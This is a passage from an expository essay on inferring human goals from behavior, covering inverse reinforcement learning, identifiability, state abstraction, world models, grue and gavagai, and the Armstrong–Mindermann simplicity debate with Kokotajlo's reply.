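Only the product of β and d affects her behavior. She sits 88% of the time if the reward gap d is 1 and her sensitivity β is 2, and also if the gap is 0.5 and her sensitivity is 4, because the product is 2 in both cases. We can't tell from her behavior whether she cares a lot about sitting and chooses somewhat carelessly, or cares half as much and chooses more carefully.

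The goal criterion doesn't depend on which is correct. It depends only on whether the gap is positive, and every compatible pair that satisfies the weak assumption gives the same answer. This is the best case for the hopeful view, because the ambiguity about how much people want things remains but doesn't affect membership.

Skalse and Abate show that the learner doesn't even need to know what kind of noise there is. They consider every planner that gives each action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. If the person has any planner in this class, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still correctly infer which actions are best. They also show that this guarantee doesn't hold if the person's planner is outside the class.

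A learner can recover more under stronger assumptions. Suppose the visitor is Boltzmann-rational with the same sensitivity everywhere, and she sits on 88% of chairs but only 73% of stumps. The reward gap for chairs is then twice the gap for stumps, whatever her sensitivity is. A learner that has the sensitivity wrong will multiply all her rewards by the same positive number, which doesn't change how she ranks policies. According to Skalse and Abate, getting the sensitivity wrong is the only mistake about a Boltzmann-rational planner that is sure to leave the ranking unchanged.

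A small change to the example can make the learner's ranking wrong. Suppose the visitor is more careful with chairs than with stumps. Her reward gap is 0.5 and her sensitivity is 4 for chairs, while both are 1 for stumps. She still sits on 88% of chairs and 73% of stumps, but sitting on a stump is now worth twice as much to her as sitting on a chair. A learner that assumes constant sensitivity will wrongly rank chairs above stumps, though it will correctly infer that sitting on either is better than passing it by.

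So coarse information can have an advantage, but the advantage comes from assuming that planners can exaggerate or understate a preference but can't reverse it. Under that assumption, we can infer the sign of the preference from behavior. Behavior may not be enough to settle another fact that is just as coarse. For example, whether the reward gap for chairs is greater than 0.7 is also a single bit, but knowing that she sits on 88% of them doesn't settle it.

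### The hidden crack again

The cracked chair violates the weak assumption. The visitor can't tell cracked chairs from sound ones, so she sits on both equally often, 88% of the time. On the intended account, sitting on a cracked chair is worse for her than passing, so she usually chooses the worse action. The assumption therefore rules out the intended account, which is the one nearly everyone would give of her. Of the five original pairs, it leaves only the greedy one, under which she wanted to sit on a cracked chair.

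A learner that relies on the assumption must conclude that cracked chairs are good for her to sit on, because under the assumption the things that are better to sit on than to pass are the things she usually sits on. The learner can recover the goal criterion because the assumption has turned it into a version of the use criterion. This does no harm for sound chairs and cacti, where the two criteria agree on the intended account. But the separate goal criterion was meant to handle cases in which people use things that don't serve them.

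The trouble comes from false beliefs, which are common. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a man, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. An observer who knew that Ben hates anchovies would have reason to think he had made a mistake. But this is knowledge of what Ben wants, and the observer could not have learned it from his behavior without an earlier assumption.

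We could weaken the assumption further, to say only that people usually choose what *looks* better to them. The cracked chair is then no exception, since it looks sound. But now we can conclude from her behavior only that she likes to sit on whatever she believes the object to be. To draw a conclusion about the object itself, we would also have to know what she believes about it, and we can't observe her beliefs directly any more than her rewards. She may believe the chair is sound and want a sound chair, or she may have seen the crack and want a cracked one.

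Economists can sometimes get around inattention, as another example from Masatlioglu and colleagues shows. A customer looks only at the first aisle of a small supermarket. She prefers jam to honey, but the shop never displays them in the same aisle, and it keeps honey in the first aisle whenever honey is in stock. So she never buys jam when honey is available. An observer who assumes that people more often choose what is better for them will wrongly conclude that she prefers honey.

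Changes in stock reveal what she noticed and what she prefers. With everything available, she buys marmalade. When the honey sells out, she switches to jam, and when the marmalade sells out too, she switches to syrup. The first switch shows that she had noticed the honey and preferred marmalade to it. The second shows that she had noticed the marmalade and preferred jam. Together, they show that she prefers jam to honey, although she has never chosen jam when both were in stock.

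This works because the customer overlooks whole products. The visitor notices the cracked chair but overlooks a fact about it, and removing other objects from the garden won't show that she overlooked it.

People can also break the weak assumption without being wrong about their situation. Skalse and Abate describe a traveler who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. The second route would be better if she always made her connections, but she knows that she sometimes misses one, so she usually takes the direct train. One of the two standard models of noisy choice allows for this prudence, because its agents favor plans that leave room for error. That model is therefore outside the class of planners for which the sign is safe.

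Impatience causes a deeper problem. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future exponentially, so that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each step of delay. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In one version, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home. At the entrance, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she is inside, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

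Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behavior doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that is best for it. Even the sign of a preference can be in doubt. In the gym example, using the exercise bike is better for her than going home when judged from the entrance, but worse when judged from beside the bike. An observer has to decide which judgment counts before concluding whether the bike is good for her to use, and that decision is another normative assumption.

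## What categories read from behavior can be used for

An observer can recover a category of seats, the things the visitor sits on, without knowing what she wants. A category is useful if we can treat its members alike. Someone who knows an object is a seat can plan to rest on it without studying it from scratch. But the members of this category are sure to share only one property, that she sits on them, and a plan may depend on others.

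### Five ways to group situations

In reinforcement learning, *state abstraction* means treating several situations as one to make a problem smaller. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) surveys the rules researchers had proposed for doing this and defines five general ones. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes what each rule guarantees. Most of the rules refer to the *value* of an action, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows some policy afterwards.

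| Situations go together if they share | Does an optimal agent's policy reveal the grouping? | Is planning with it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The same one-step model: each action brings the same reward and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities | No | Yes |
| The same action values under every policy | No | Yes |
| The same action values under the best policy | No | Yes |
| The same best action, with the same value | No | Yes |
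| The same best action | Yes | No |

Planning is safe if the best policy for the grouped problem is also best for the original one.

The middle column follows from a simple example. A faultless agent that sometimes takes each action that ties for best reveals its best actions, so we can group situations by them. Suppose that a visitor comes across objects in a random order that her actions don't affect, and that passing one is worth 0. Under the first of two reward functions, sitting on either the chair or the stump is worth 1. Under the second, sitting on the chair is still worth 1, but sitting on the stump is worth 0.5. A faultless visitor sits on both objects either way. But all five rules group the chair with the stump under the first reward function, while only the rule about best actions does so under the second. The other four groupings therefore fail the test for recoverable extensions,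 even for a visitor who never makes a mistake.

The one-step model includes reward as well as physics, so an observer can't learn all of it without knowing something about goals. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines this rule as joining situations only if both their rewards and their transitions match.

Unless we assume the visitor makes no mistakes, her policy shows only which situations she treats alike, and the action she takes in them may not be the best one.

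### When a shared best action misleads a planner

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an example of what can go wrong, adapted here to use seats. A path forks. The left branch is dull, with a reward of 0, and leads to a comfortable chair, where sitting is worth 3. The right branch has a view, worth 1, and leads to a hard stump, where sitting is also worth 1. The best plan is to go left, for a total of 3 instead of 2, and the best action at either seat is to sit.

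A machine that groups situations by best action treats both branches as leading to "a seat". Whatever value it gives a seat is the same for both branches, so the view makes the right branch look better by 1. The machine goes right and ends up with 2.

The category is good enough to describe the best policy, "go left, then sit on the seat", because that policy doesn't distinguish chairs from stumps. A machine that copied a faultless visitor would do well, but it would run into trouble if it used the category to work out its own plan. Jong and Stone credit the computer scientist Andrew McCallum with the general point that the distinctions needed to state the best policy may not be enough to find it.

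Walsh and colleagues compare three of the rules in a small grid world. The agent's situation has four features: its position (X and Y), a color and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can advance the color or the counter by one, and each returns to zero after reaching a limit. Advancing the counter always costs 1. Advancing the color costs 1 plus the number of the current color, so it costs 1 at color 0 and 4 at color 3. The rules keep different features:

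- *Same optimal values* keeps Color, Y and X. Color affects how costly it is to advance the color, so it matters to the value of that action, even though the action is never the best one.
- *Same best action and value* keeps Y and X.
- *Same best action* keeps only X, because the best action doesn't depend on Y.

None of the three rules keeps the counter, which has no effect on the value of any action. If the color and the counter each have ten settings, every location has a hundred versions. Grouping by optimal values reduces these to ten, and the other two rules reduce them to one. Keeping X alone gives the smallest problem, but planning with it produces a suboptimal policy because it leaves out Y, which affects how much reward the agent can still obtain. According to Walsh and colleagues, grouping by best action and value gives the smallest problem that still guarantees optimal planning.

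Grouping situations by their best action therefore leaves out how good each situation is. This matters for the proposal that coarse information about goals is enough. The sign of a preference is enough to decide whether a stump is good to sit on, but not to decide whether a better seat is worth a duller walk.

Jong and Stone use the coarse grouping safely by letting the machine ignore a feature only while it carries out an optional routine. Their test case is a simulated taxi with 500 possible situations. The passenger's destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is on board, so the machine can ignore it during a routine for fetching the passenger. The machine still considers every feature when it decides whether to start the routine, and it learns from its rewards where the routine is a mistake. An observer who has only the visitor's behavior can't use this method, because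 it depends on receiving rewards.

Real objects add another difficulty, since no two chairs are exactly alike. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that rules that group only identical situations don't help in such cases, and they study approximate rules instead. But judging whether two chairs are nearly equally good also requires information about reward.

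### Why the values stay hidden

Watching a faultless agent for longer in the same environment doesn't reveal the missing values. One reason is *potential shaping*, the name for the scheme in which somebody credits the visitor for arriving at each spot and takes the credit back, with interest, when she leaves. To apply it, choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each situation s. Whenever an action leads from s to s′, add

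γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the *discount factor*, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Over a long series of actions, each credit cancels the next charge, and only the first charge, −Φ(s), remains. The value of every action in s therefore falls by the same amount, and the best action is still the best.

Suppose the visitor can sit in the shade or in the sun, and at each step she either stays where she is or switches. Staying is worth 1 and switching is worth 0. Each step of delay halves a reward, so γ is 0.5. Now give the shade a potential of 1 and the sun a potential of 0:

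| | In the shade: stay / switch | In the sun: stay / switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before shaping | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Value before shaping | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Reward after shaping | 0.5 / −1 | 1 / 0.5 |
| Value after shaping | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 |

Staying is the best action in both places, before and after shaping. But shaping makes their equal values unequal, so a rule that groups situations by optimal values no longer groups the two places together. Shaping can also remove differences in value. If we set each situation's potential equal to the value of its best action, all of those values become 0, and grouping by best action and value becomes the same as grouping by best action alone.

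Shaping also leaves behavior unchanged under both standard models of noisy choice, so noise doesn't remove the ambiguity. But the ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. A learner can adopt any of the shaped reward functions, group situations by the values it implies, and plan safely, because shaping doesn't change how the reward function ranks policies. In that environment, though, the learner could simply have copied the faultless agent, so a category is more useful when it helps with something new.

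### New objects and changed conditions

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function learned under one set of conditions may be badly wrong under another. Their example is a grid on which an agent can step up, down, left or right. The ground is slippery, so a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Steps in other directions slip in the same way.

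Here are two reward functions for this grid, with invented numbers. The first gives 1 for ending up anywhere to the right. The second gives −1 for ending up straight to the right and 2 for ending up diagonally to the right. Each gives the opposite amounts for moving left, and 0 for moving straight up or down. On slippery ground, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 both equal 1, so we can't tell them apart from the agent's behavior there. On dry ground, every step goes straight, so the first favors going right and the second favors going left.

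The change in conditions can be very small. Skalse and Abate show that if the effects of actions change at all, even in a single situation, some reward functions that fit the old behavior are as far apart as possible under the new conditions. This holds for agents that always choose optimally and for both standard models of noisy choice.

A change in patience can do the same. Suppose a visitor with a discount factor of 0.9 can go straight to a café or stop at a viewpoint on the way. Adding 90 to the reward for going to the viewpoint and subtracting 100 from the reward for going on from there to the café makes no difference to her, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. For a less patient person with a discount factor of 0.8, the same changes raise the value of the detour by 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10. Multiplying both changes by a hundred would raise it by 1,000, which could outweigh everything else that person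 wants.

These results matter for objects that an observer hasn't yet seen anyone use. Suppose the gardener brings in a swivel stool. An observer who has seen only part of the visitor's policy has to work out whether the stool belongs with the seats. The observer could assume that she will treat the stool like the objects it resembles, but would then have to decide which resemblances matter. The observer could also infer her reward function from the chairs and stumps, and use it to predict what she would do with the stool. But the stool turns when she sits on it and the chairs don't, so the inferred reward function may be wrong for the stool.

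These are worst cases. The reward function that penalizes straight steps and rewards diagonal ones is strange, and its rewards must depend on where a step happens to end as well as on the situation and the action. Most people would reject it immediately, but rejecting it requires another normative assumption.

### What behavior can reveal about the world

Behavior may be a better guide to the physical side of functional concepts, such as whether an object will hold a person's weight. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and an environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead infers the environment from a policy and known goals. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent's policy determines an approximate *world model*, meaning the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation.

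Their method gives the agent choices. Suppose a folding chair sometimes jams, and we want to know how often. We tell the agent to achieve either of two things. It can press the left button and then have the chair jam at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or press the right button and then have the chair jam more than 30 times. The buttons only show which option the agent has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier option. By repeating this with numbers other than 30, we can find where its choice changes, which tells us roughly how often the chair jams.

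Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can observe its environment fully and that it is competent at every goal with up to n successive subgoals. Competent means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

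When an outcome has a probability of one half, the policy of an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals with up to 101 subgoals can be used to estimate that probability with an error of at most about 0.07. The proof needs only a small subset of these goals, but it does need goals with several steps. An agent that achieves immediate results perfectly but can do nothing more may have a policy that contains no information about these probabilities.

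In experiments with 20 situations and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate models on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that can't observe everything, and to agents that choose at random and have a failure rate below one half.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any imperfect agent in a broad class, and any limit we set on its failure rate, the agent will exceed that limit on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore recover only the parts of the world model that the agent demonstrably handles well. To check this, they need a good independent estimate of the probabilities in question. In a simulated maze, they put a key and a door where the agent passed the check, and a pen and paper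 where it failed. The agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

Lu and colleagues also prove a result that resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the world in which the same behavior counts as competent. An observer who doesn't know how the world works can therefore explain away a mistake by changing the world model. Similarly, an observer who uses the greedy pair explains away the visitor's mistake about the cracked chair by attributing different goals to her.

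Behavior that serves a single goal reveals much less about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that an observer who starts with no idea how the environment works can learn n log₂ m bits about it from a policy that is optimal for one known reward function, where n is the number of situations and m is the number of actions. For 20 situations and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full world model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities.

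An observer who can look inside the agent may need fewer goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover world models from an agent's learned action values, its policies and known reward functions. One goal can still leave the world ambiguous. In a maze, an action's value shows how far the next spot is from the goal, but not which of several equally distant spots it is. More goals help to tell these spots apart. For a simulated robot arm, four goals were enough to recover an accurate model.

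All of these methods need known goals. Richens and colleagues know what their agent is trying to do because they give it instructions and assume it is competent enough to follow them. Nobody has given the visitor instructions. If we already knew her goals, including whether she minds a chair collapsing under her, and could rely on her competence, we might learn from her choices how likely each chair is to collapse.

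## Whether preferring simple hypotheses removes the ambiguity

Any set of examples fits many concepts, just as behavior fits many goals, yet people learn what "chair" means from a limited number of chairs. They must favor some concepts over others, and a natural guess is that they favor simple ones, a preference philosophers call *Occam's razor*. If this preference is enough to learn concepts, it might also be enough to rule out the strange accounts of the visitor to the garden.

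### Grue and gavagai

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the color word *grue* to show how much examples leave open. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first examined after the date would be green under one hypothesis and blue under the other.

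The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't reject "grue" as contrived just because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", so that it covers blue things examined before the date and green things otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem contrived to them. The two languages are symmetrical, so their form gives no reason to prefer ours.

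Goodman himself answered that people rely on "green" because they have relied on it so often before. Quine (1969) appealed instead to similarity, arguing that two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones would be if only one were green. But he admitted that similarity has dubious scientific standing, even though nothing is more basic to thought and language.

Quine's best-known example concerns a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in front of another rabbit and then an owl. The speaker says yes to the rabbit and no to the owl. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* points out, these answers fit "undetached rabbit part" just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit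 there are also its ears. Pointing doesn't help, since anybody who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "same", and a different translation of that word can make "rabbit part" fit again.

In practice, linguists choose the translation "rabbit". Quine thought they follow an unspoken maxim, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), that a short expression probably refers to a lasting object that moves as a whole against its background. He held that this choice has no objective basis, meaning that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the linguist lacks evidence.

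Watching the visitor for longer won't resolve the ambiguity about her goals, because all compatible pairs agree about everything she would ever do. The same is true of "gavagai" if "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" both fit everything a speaker would ever say. By contrast, anyone can find out whether emeralds are green or grue by waiting for the date.

### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner with no preference among hypotheses can't predict anything, even where waiting would reveal the answer. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple proof. Suppose a learner has to sort four objects into chairs and other things, and considers all sixteen possible labelings equally likely. Once it is told the right labels for three objects, two labelings remain, and they disagree about the fourth object, so the learner knows no more about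 that object than it did at the start. The same is true of any number of objects. Averaged over every possible labeling, any method gets half of the unseen objects wrong.

The trouble comes from treating all labelings as equally likely, since nearly all labelings of a large collection have no more pattern than a series of coin tosses. Lattimore and Hutter give more weight to simple labelings. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A very short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses would probably need about a million bits. The *Solomonoff prior* gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is still a bias, but Lattimore and Hutter call it universal because it favors structure without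 favoring any particular kind.

Under this prior, some method does better than chance on average. Lattimore and Hutter describe that result as extremely weak, since the advantage may be tiny. Their main theorem is more useful. It concerns a learner that adopts the simplest labeling consistent with the labels it has seen. If these are a small random sample from a large collection, the learner's error rate on the remaining objects is at most roughly

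2K / m,

where K is the complexity of the correct labeling in bits, given a list of the objects, and m is the number of labels it has seen. Suppose the rule that separates chairs from other things takes 5,000 bits to write down, and the learner sees a million labels from a collection of a hundred million objects. It will then mislabel at most about 1% of the rest.

The sample has to be broad. In one of their examples, sixteen objects have the binary numbers 0000 to 1111, and the correct label for each is its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels sees only zeros, so it concludes that every label is 0 and gets the other eight wrong. If a coin toss had decided whether it saw each label, it would very likely have found the rule. The example is a small version of Goodman's puzzle, with the first eight objects as the emeralds examined before the date. A preference for simplicity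 favors "green", which would be a mistake if emeralds were grue. Random sampling would reveal the mistake, but the sample would have to include emeralds examined after the date, which nobody can obtain in advance.

Simplicity also depends on the language in which we write the programs, just as "green" is simple in English but complicated in the language of grue and bleen. Changing the language changes the complexity of any hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits. If examples can eventually separate the hypotheses, a learner with an awkward language therefore needs some extra examples but can still learn. The choice of language can matter much more when two hypotheses fit all the data there will ever be, because a difference of a few bits may then be the only basis for choosing between them.

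### Predicting what people will call a chair

A preference for simplicity helps only if the right answers tend to be simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this by using neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets. If a network predicts the labels well, the network and a list of corrections take less space to store than the labels themselves. This worked for two standard datasets of labeled images and for most of the tables of data they tried. It almost certainly would have failed if the labels had been random.

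Neural networks also seem biased toward simple answers. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was far more likely to produce number sequences with short descriptions, and that this bias was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained networks had it. Networks designed for photographs could also learn from airline delay data arranged as a picture, although the data has nothing like the structure of an image.

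None of this proves that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argues that the theory of learning supports methods that favor the most complex hypotheses just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann omits features of the theory that rule out such methods. But they defend the preference for simplicity as a practical basis for designing algorithms and don't claim it solves the philosophical problem.

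Guessing which objects people will call chairs, or sit on, is an ordinary prediction problem. People's behavior supplies the labels, and the learner can use more behavior to find its mistakes, such as guessing that a swivel stool isn't a chair when people call it one. The correct labeling also has limited complexity, however many objects there are, because a full description of the people who apply the word would be enough to generate it. So with enough random examples, a learner that prefers simple labelings will label nearly all the remaining objects correctly without any view about what people want.

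This is a guarantee in principle. A full description of a person would be enormous, so if "chair" had no shorter rule, the guarantee would require an enormous number of examples. No computer can run Lattimore and Hutter's learner exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for everything. They suggest approximating it with ordinary compression software. The results of Goldblum and colleagues give some reason to expect that real learners can do well with far fewer examples than the guarantee requires.

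Goodman's appeal to habit is also more convincing here than it was for emeralds, because people's habits of speech affect what they will call the next piece of furniture but not what color the next emerald will be.

### Why simplicity may not find the goals

Preferring simple hypotheses is the standard way around theorems of this kind, so Armstrong and Mindermann checked whether it also works for theirs. They measured the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs both, and asked which compatible pairs are simplest.

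Their Proposition 7 concerns three pairs that they call *degenerate*: the indifferent pair, the greedy pair and the double negation of the greedy pair. The proof builds all three from the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three. The greedy pair, for example, needs only a reward function that rewards whatever π does and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. If these instructions never add more than c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

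Proposition 8 uses the same idea. Negating both parts of any compatible pair gives another compatible pair that is at most c bits longer. Negating both parts again restores the original pair, so the two pairs differ in length by at most c bits. The intended account of the visitor is therefore about as simple as the account with both parts negated, under which she wants to sit on the cactus.

Both proofs are sound, but they matter only if c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is small in any reasonable programming language, where finding the highest of several numbers takes only a short loop. They acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the intended pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes pages to write. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

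They also considered other measures of simplicity. One could count running time as well as length, but the greedy pair need not be slow. Its planner can recognize the form of the reward function and run the policy just once, rather than four times to work out the rewards of four possible actions. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a patchwork that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

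Neither proposition shows that the intended pair is more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann propose this as Conjecture 9, which holds that a reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgments about rationality, is not close to the simplest. They don't try to prove it, since a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and that definition would probably solve the whole problem. They give three arguments for it.

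Human error is complicated. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need these details, because each one implies either that people are never wrong or that they are always wrong.

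Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgments about rationality depend on who is making them. Even people's opinions about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Choosing a reasonable pair therefore requires information about the person judging, which the behavior doesn't contain. They also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behavior to goals, which they call indicative, but not a proof.

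### Kokotajlo's reply and Armstrong's answers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, accepted the proofs but not the conclusion. Every degenerate pair has to contain the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy may be to write the intended planner and reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. If so, each degenerate pair is the intended pair with something added, so a search that starts with the shortest programs will find the intended pair first.

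Suppose the intended pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 100. The degenerate pairs are then only 0.01% longer, as Proposition 7 requires. But the Solomonoff prior halves the weight for every additional bit, so even this small difference gives the intended pair 2^100 times the weight of each degenerate pair.

Kokotajlo thinks the three arguments for the conjecture leave this possibility open. The behavior is complex, so the intended pair can be extremely complex and still be the simplest way to generate it. The pair contains information that the behavior doesn't, but so does any program that generates the behavior, including the shortest. A long search without success is weak evidence, because physicists haven't finished their search either.

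Kokotajlo's main objection is a comparison with physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, much as applying a planner to a reward function explains a person's behavior. Physics has degenerate pairs too. The universe might have started out empty, with a single law that lists everything that then happens. Somebody who believed this would have to say, absurdly, that events would have been exactly the same if the nuclear launch codes had appeared on the internet, because the law lists them whatever the circumstances. Yet most people don't conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics. Kokotajlo suspected that it would ultimately fail for human goals, but thought that Armstrong and Mindermann hadn't shown this.

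Armstrong answered that the intended pair, together with the environment, determines both the person's behavior and how far they fall short of their goals in every situation. Armstrong compared this to two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and one that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The second file has to be larger unless the second picture follows from the first. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is in dispute, since if the shortest program for the behavior is the intended pair, the information about mistakes adds no length. Armstrong granted that some simple method might extract that information from the behavior, but took the failure to find one so far as evidence against it.

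The failure to find a usable method seems to be weak evidence about whether a short description exists. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right, one method can be stated in a sentence: find the shortest program that generates the behavior, and split it into a planner and a reward function. Nobody could have carried it out, because no general procedure finds shortest programs.

Armstrong also argued that physics is a different kind of problem. With unlimited data and reasoning power, physicists could finish their work, but someone who knew a person's entire policy would still have to decide how to divide it into a planner and a reward function. Kokotajlo replied that physicists who knew everything that will ever happen would still need to separate laws from conditions to say what would have happened otherwise. A commenter argued that the laws of physics operate at every moment, so the history of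 the universe shows what they do with a vast number of different inputs. We see a person's planner at work with only one reward function, so we never learn what it would do with another.

Another commenter raised a more serious problem for Kokotajlo's hypothesis. Predicting behavior doesn't require dividing it into a planner and a reward function, and the commenter would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads driving everything they do. If they don't, the shortest program for their behavior probably isn't a planner applied to a reward function, and there is no particular reason to expect a search for the simplest pair to find the intended one. Armstrong makes a related point in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, that the reason for attributing preferences to people is to work out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better. Kokotajlo largely agreed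 with the commenter. He expected the simplest account of a person to have many parts, and expected people to disagree about which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct.

### What survives

Kokotajlo's reply shows that Proposition 7 can't settle the question by itself. The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but we don't know whether the intended pair is simpler than they are. The conjecture that it is no simpler remains plausible, mainly because there is little reason to think that the shortest description of human behavior has the form of a planner and a reward function.

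Proposition 8 holds up better. Kokotajlo objected that if it showed that preferring simple theories fails here, it would show the same everywhere, because any theory can be given a pair of reversals that cancel out. But the opposite account of the visitor doesn't need any additions. "She likes chairs and picks the higher number" is no shorter than "She dislikes chairs and picks the lower number". Physics has a similar symmetry, since we could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on every charge without changing any predictions. Physicists regard the two versions as notations for one theory, so the choice between them is harmless. But choosing the wrong account of a person's goals can do a great deal of harm, because a machine that acts on it will do the opposite of what the person wants, such as bringing the visitor a cactus.

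Choosing between an account and its opposite takes only one bit, and Armstrong thinks that two bits would exclude all the degenerate pairs. But he expects others nearly as bad to take their place, and says that anyone who keeps excluding them will end up specifying the intended pair by hand. In his view, the intended account seems simple to people only because they already understand one another instinctively, and that understanding is very hard to write as a program. This resembles Goodman's point about language, since the intended account may be short in terms that come naturally to people and long in most others. Giving a machine people's natural terms would amount to giving it their normative assumptions.

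A learner that needs only coarse information may need fewer assumptions about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what is best for them, and assumes that their average loss from mistakes shrinks toward zero over time. Under this assumption, their behavior reveals which action they prefer in each situation, but in general nothing else about their preferences. This is enough for the goal criterion, which depends only on whether sitting on an object is better than passing it. But the assumption excludes anyone who keeps making the same harmful mistake, and preferring simple hypotheses doesn't help us determine whether a given person does so.

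### Gavagai again

Armstrong worries less about ambiguity in words than in goals. In a discussion of "gavagai", he imagines a pattern in the speaker's brain that becomes active whenever they say the word, and asks what it correlates with in the world. If the speaker thinks rabbits are omens, "gavagai" might mean that a storm is coming. But rabbits and storms each sometimes occur without the other, so enough observations will show which one the pattern matches better.

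This test can't separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Armstrong responds that if no situation the speaker would ordinarily meet can separate them, the two meanings count as the same, and the word stands for both. We might check whether other patterns in the speaker's brain, such as one for "part", also become active. That would tell us how the speaker's concepts are connected, but it wouldn't change what the word goes with in the world.

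A learner can treat "chair" in the same way and ignore differences in meaning that never affect what people call a chair. An unusual situation can make such a difference matter. For example, somebody might bolt a kitchen chair to the wall of a space station, where nobody can sit down in the normal way. Few people have had a reason to decide whether "chair" applies to it. If we asked them, they would probably give an answer, and the learner could record it. But as Armstrong says of rabbits, we couldn't be sure whether they had meant this all along or were extending the word to a new case.

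## Whether shared structure in the world picks out the concept

People may learn the same meaning of "chair" from different chairs because they prefer simple hypotheses. Another explanation is that the world has a structure that any good observer would pick up, which is the idea behind the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of this idea precise in *Natural Latents*. They note that babies learn new words from a few examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word.

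### Two conditions for a shared concept

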